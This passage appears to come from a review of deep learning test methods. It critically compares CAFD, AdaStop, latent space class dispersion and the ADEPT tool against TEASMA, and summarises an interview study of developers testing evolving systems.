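Three of the four people who wrote TEASMA have since worked on choosing individual inputs to label, in *CAFD* (Abbasishahkoo, Dadkhah and Briand, 2026). *CAFD* leaves mutation-based methods out of its comparison because running every unlabelled input on many mutants takes too long. Its method combines the classifier's uncertainty, the input's distance to the training images, and the concepts that a vision-language model recognises in the input. For each concept, it uses the training images to estimate how often the classifier fails when that concept is present.

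CAFD ranked the whole ImageNet test set in about 14 minutes. When the budget allowed labels for 1 to 5 per cent of the inputs, its fault detection rate averaged 10 to 19 per cent higher than the next best method's, depending on the dataset. The researchers counted faults by clustering mispredictions, so these figures depend on how well the clusters represent faults.

A tester can also decide during labelling when to stop. *AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares the cost of a label with the value of finding a fault. If a label costs 1 dollar and a new fault is worth 20 dollars, labelling is worthwhile as long as at least one label in 20 reveals a new fault. The method estimates this rate during testing and stops when it falls too low. In the paper's experiments, it found 65 to 84 per cent of the faults with 9 to 31 per cent of the labelling budget. Because it uses results from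 the new inputs, it should depend less than TEASMA on how closely those inputs resemble the training data.

### Latent Space Class Dispersion

Vekariya, Golagha and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Space Class Dispersion*, propose a measure that takes much less computation than mutation score. It uses the outputs of the network's last layer before softmax. For each class, the tester averages the outputs for the training images to find a centre, then calculates the mean distance from that centre to the outputs for the test images. The measure is the average of these mean distances over all classes.

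Suppose a network has two outputs and the centre of class A is at (8, 2). Two test images of class A produce outputs of (8, 5) and (4, 5), which are 3 and 5 away from the centre, so the mean distance for the class is 4. If the mean distance for class B is 2, the dispersion of the suite is 3.

The researchers tested the measure on digits, house numbers and traffic signs. They compared ordinary test images with misclassified images that they had altered, for example by adding fog or blur. Dispersion rose from 25 to 57 for digits, from 6 to 11 for house numbers and from 56 to about 188 for traffic signs. A rise was almost certain, because a misclassified image usually lies far from the centre of its true class.

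They also report that dispersion has a correlation of 0.87 with mutation score, compared with 0.25 for distance surprise coverage. But they calculated a separate "mutation score" for each of 129 mutants, as the share of test images on which that mutant disagrees with the original. To choose between suites, a tester needs to know whether a suite with higher dispersion kills more mutants. The correlation shows only that more heavily damaged mutants have more dispersed outputs.

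Ordinary accuracy correlated even more strongly with the same score, at −0.95. Calculating dispersion requires the true labels, so anyone who can calculate it can also calculate accuracy. For the same reason, dispersion can't replace the measures in TEASMA for judging unlabelled suites.

The measure is fast because it compares each test image with one centre instead of searching through the training images. Vekariya and colleagues calculated it for all 129 mutants in under three minutes, while a parallel version of distance surprise took about 100 minutes. It could usefully supplement accuracy if it predicted how many faults a labelled suite reveals, but the researchers did not test this.

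### Running several measures on one suite

Until recently, a tester who wanted to compare several measures had to install a separate research program for each. Kao and colleagues built ADEPT to run them all with the same command. Besides the measures already described, it includes a measure of how well a suite covers the decision boundary. It can also make pre-training and post-training mutants.

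ADEPT stores the mutants, the activation traces and other intermediate results, so it can reuse them for the next suite. This would help with TEASMA, which scores thousands of subsets of the same training data. However, ADEPT reports the plain share of mutants killed, which correlated much less with faults than the class-level score did. It also gives only the scores, so the tester would still have to cluster the mispredictions and fit the curve. For measures that need access to the network, it supports only models built with the Keras library.

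Kao and colleagues cite interviews in which developers said existing measures were hard to use because the tools work in different ways, fit poorly with other software or have no public code. You, Wang and colleagues interviewed these 22 developers, who came from various fields, for *Navigating the Testing of Evolving Deep Learning Systems* (2025). The developers also had trouble collecting test data, dealing with differences between offline tests and live use, and catching regression faults, where an update breaks something that used to work.

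TEASMA would not remove these difficulties. Its predictions are least reliable when live inputs differ from the training data, and every retrained classifier needs new clusters, new mutants and a new curve. The study's 22 interviews are enough to identify such problems, but too few to establish how many developers use adequacy measures.
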